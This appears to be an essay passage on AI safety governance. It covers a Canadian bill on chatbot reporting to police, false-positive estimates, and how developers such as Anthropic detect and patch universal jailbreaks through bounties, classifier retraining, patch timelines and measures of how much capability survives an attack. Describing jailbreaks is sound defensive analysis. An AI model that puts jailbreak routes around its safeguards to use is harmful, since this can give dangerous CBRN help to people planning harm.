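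The regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, an analysis by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In early December the bill was still before a committee, which will consider amendments in the new year.

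### How much to report

Canada already requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material. A reporting duty is easier to write for pictures than for conversations, because possessing the picture is usually a crime, while a violent conversation may be fiction, fantasy or a plan. Even reports about pictures can be wrong. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown says that automatic reporting has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. He expects more users to be wrongly flagged as OpenAI reports more.

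A rough calculation supports him. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million and OpenAI wrongly referred one in 100,000 to the police each year, the police would receive 5,000 reports about harmless people. Some of those people would be in distress, and a visit from armed officers could make things worse. Other users might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they didn't intend to act on, and so miss any encouragement from it to get help.

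Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects more broadly that the bill would expose private chats to police review. The article suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 might include the police. But the section requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, and doesn't require the company to hand over the conversation. The worry is more convincing as a prediction about incentives. A company that has to publish its criteria and faces lawsuits over one person it didn't report has good reason to report many people who pose no danger.

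Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rejects both a rule to report every disturbing conversation, which would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy, and a private threshold, which leaves the public unable to tell whether the system works. Disclosing the threshold would have helped with the second problem by letting outsiders object to the imminence test before February 2026, though they still would not have known about any particular account.

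The case for reporting is stronger for a suspected CBRN plot, because far more people could die and a ban leaves the plotter free to use another company's model. But the alarms are much less likely to be correct, and many come from researchers or people testing the filter. A sensible procedure would have experts read the account's whole history before anyone calls the police. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's response to a breach could include having the ability to contact law enforcement "when appropriate" and keeping the logs needed to do so.

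### Repairing a miss

When a platform finds a hateful post that its filter missed, it can remove the post, which fixes most of the problem. It can then check its prevalence figures to see whether such misses are becoming rarer. After a CBRN miss, removing the answer achieves little, so the company has to find out how the user got it and stop the method from working again.

A developer may first have to discover that its filter missed something. Anthropic's 2025 report lists several sources of warning. Slower classifiers search past traffic for jailbreaks, outside firms watch public forums and black markets, and a bounty programme pays people who report a universal jailbreak. The rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how well and how widely the jailbreak worked. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. It planned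 to reconsider the rewards if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. The bounty hunters' attacks can also be used to test whether the slower classifiers detect a successful jailbreak.

How urgently the company needs to respond depends partly on how well known the jailbreak is and how much of the model's ability survives it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult multiple-choice science test with and without two attacks. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack preserved roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second only about a seventh. A published jailbreak that preserves half is a much more serious problem.

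Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Retraining a classifier on variations of a reported jailbreak took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. An attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months.

These times determine how often a new public jailbreak can appear if, as Anthropic expected, a public jailbreak is to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak stays open for five days, a new one can appear only once every 25 to 50 days. If one takes 60 days to fix, the next should not appear until 300 to 600 days after the first. A single deep flaw could therefore use up the allowed days for a long time, even if the company fixed every ordinary jailbreak within a week.

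A classifier can also go offline. Anthropic considers an outage that lets harmful questions get answered somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. The safer design returns an error whenever the filter isn't working. Users of an ordinary moderation tool might reasonably prefer to keep the service running, since a few unfiltered hours would usually do less damage than shutting it down.

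If patches come too slowly, the company can restrict the model, as Anthropic did in advance with Fable 5. Anthropic's 2025 report gives examples of what the company might do if jailbreaks became too common, including adding layers of defence, using more expensive classifiers and raising bounties. The report does not commit the company to any of these measures, and withdrawing a model is not among the examples.

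None of these repairs deals with the people who used the jailbreak before the company closed it. If the company has kept its logs, it can search them with the retrained classifier and find the accounts that received detailed answers. Most will probably belong to hobbyists and bounty hunters. Reviewers then have to work out whether any account belongs to someone building a weapon, who may already have all the help they need.
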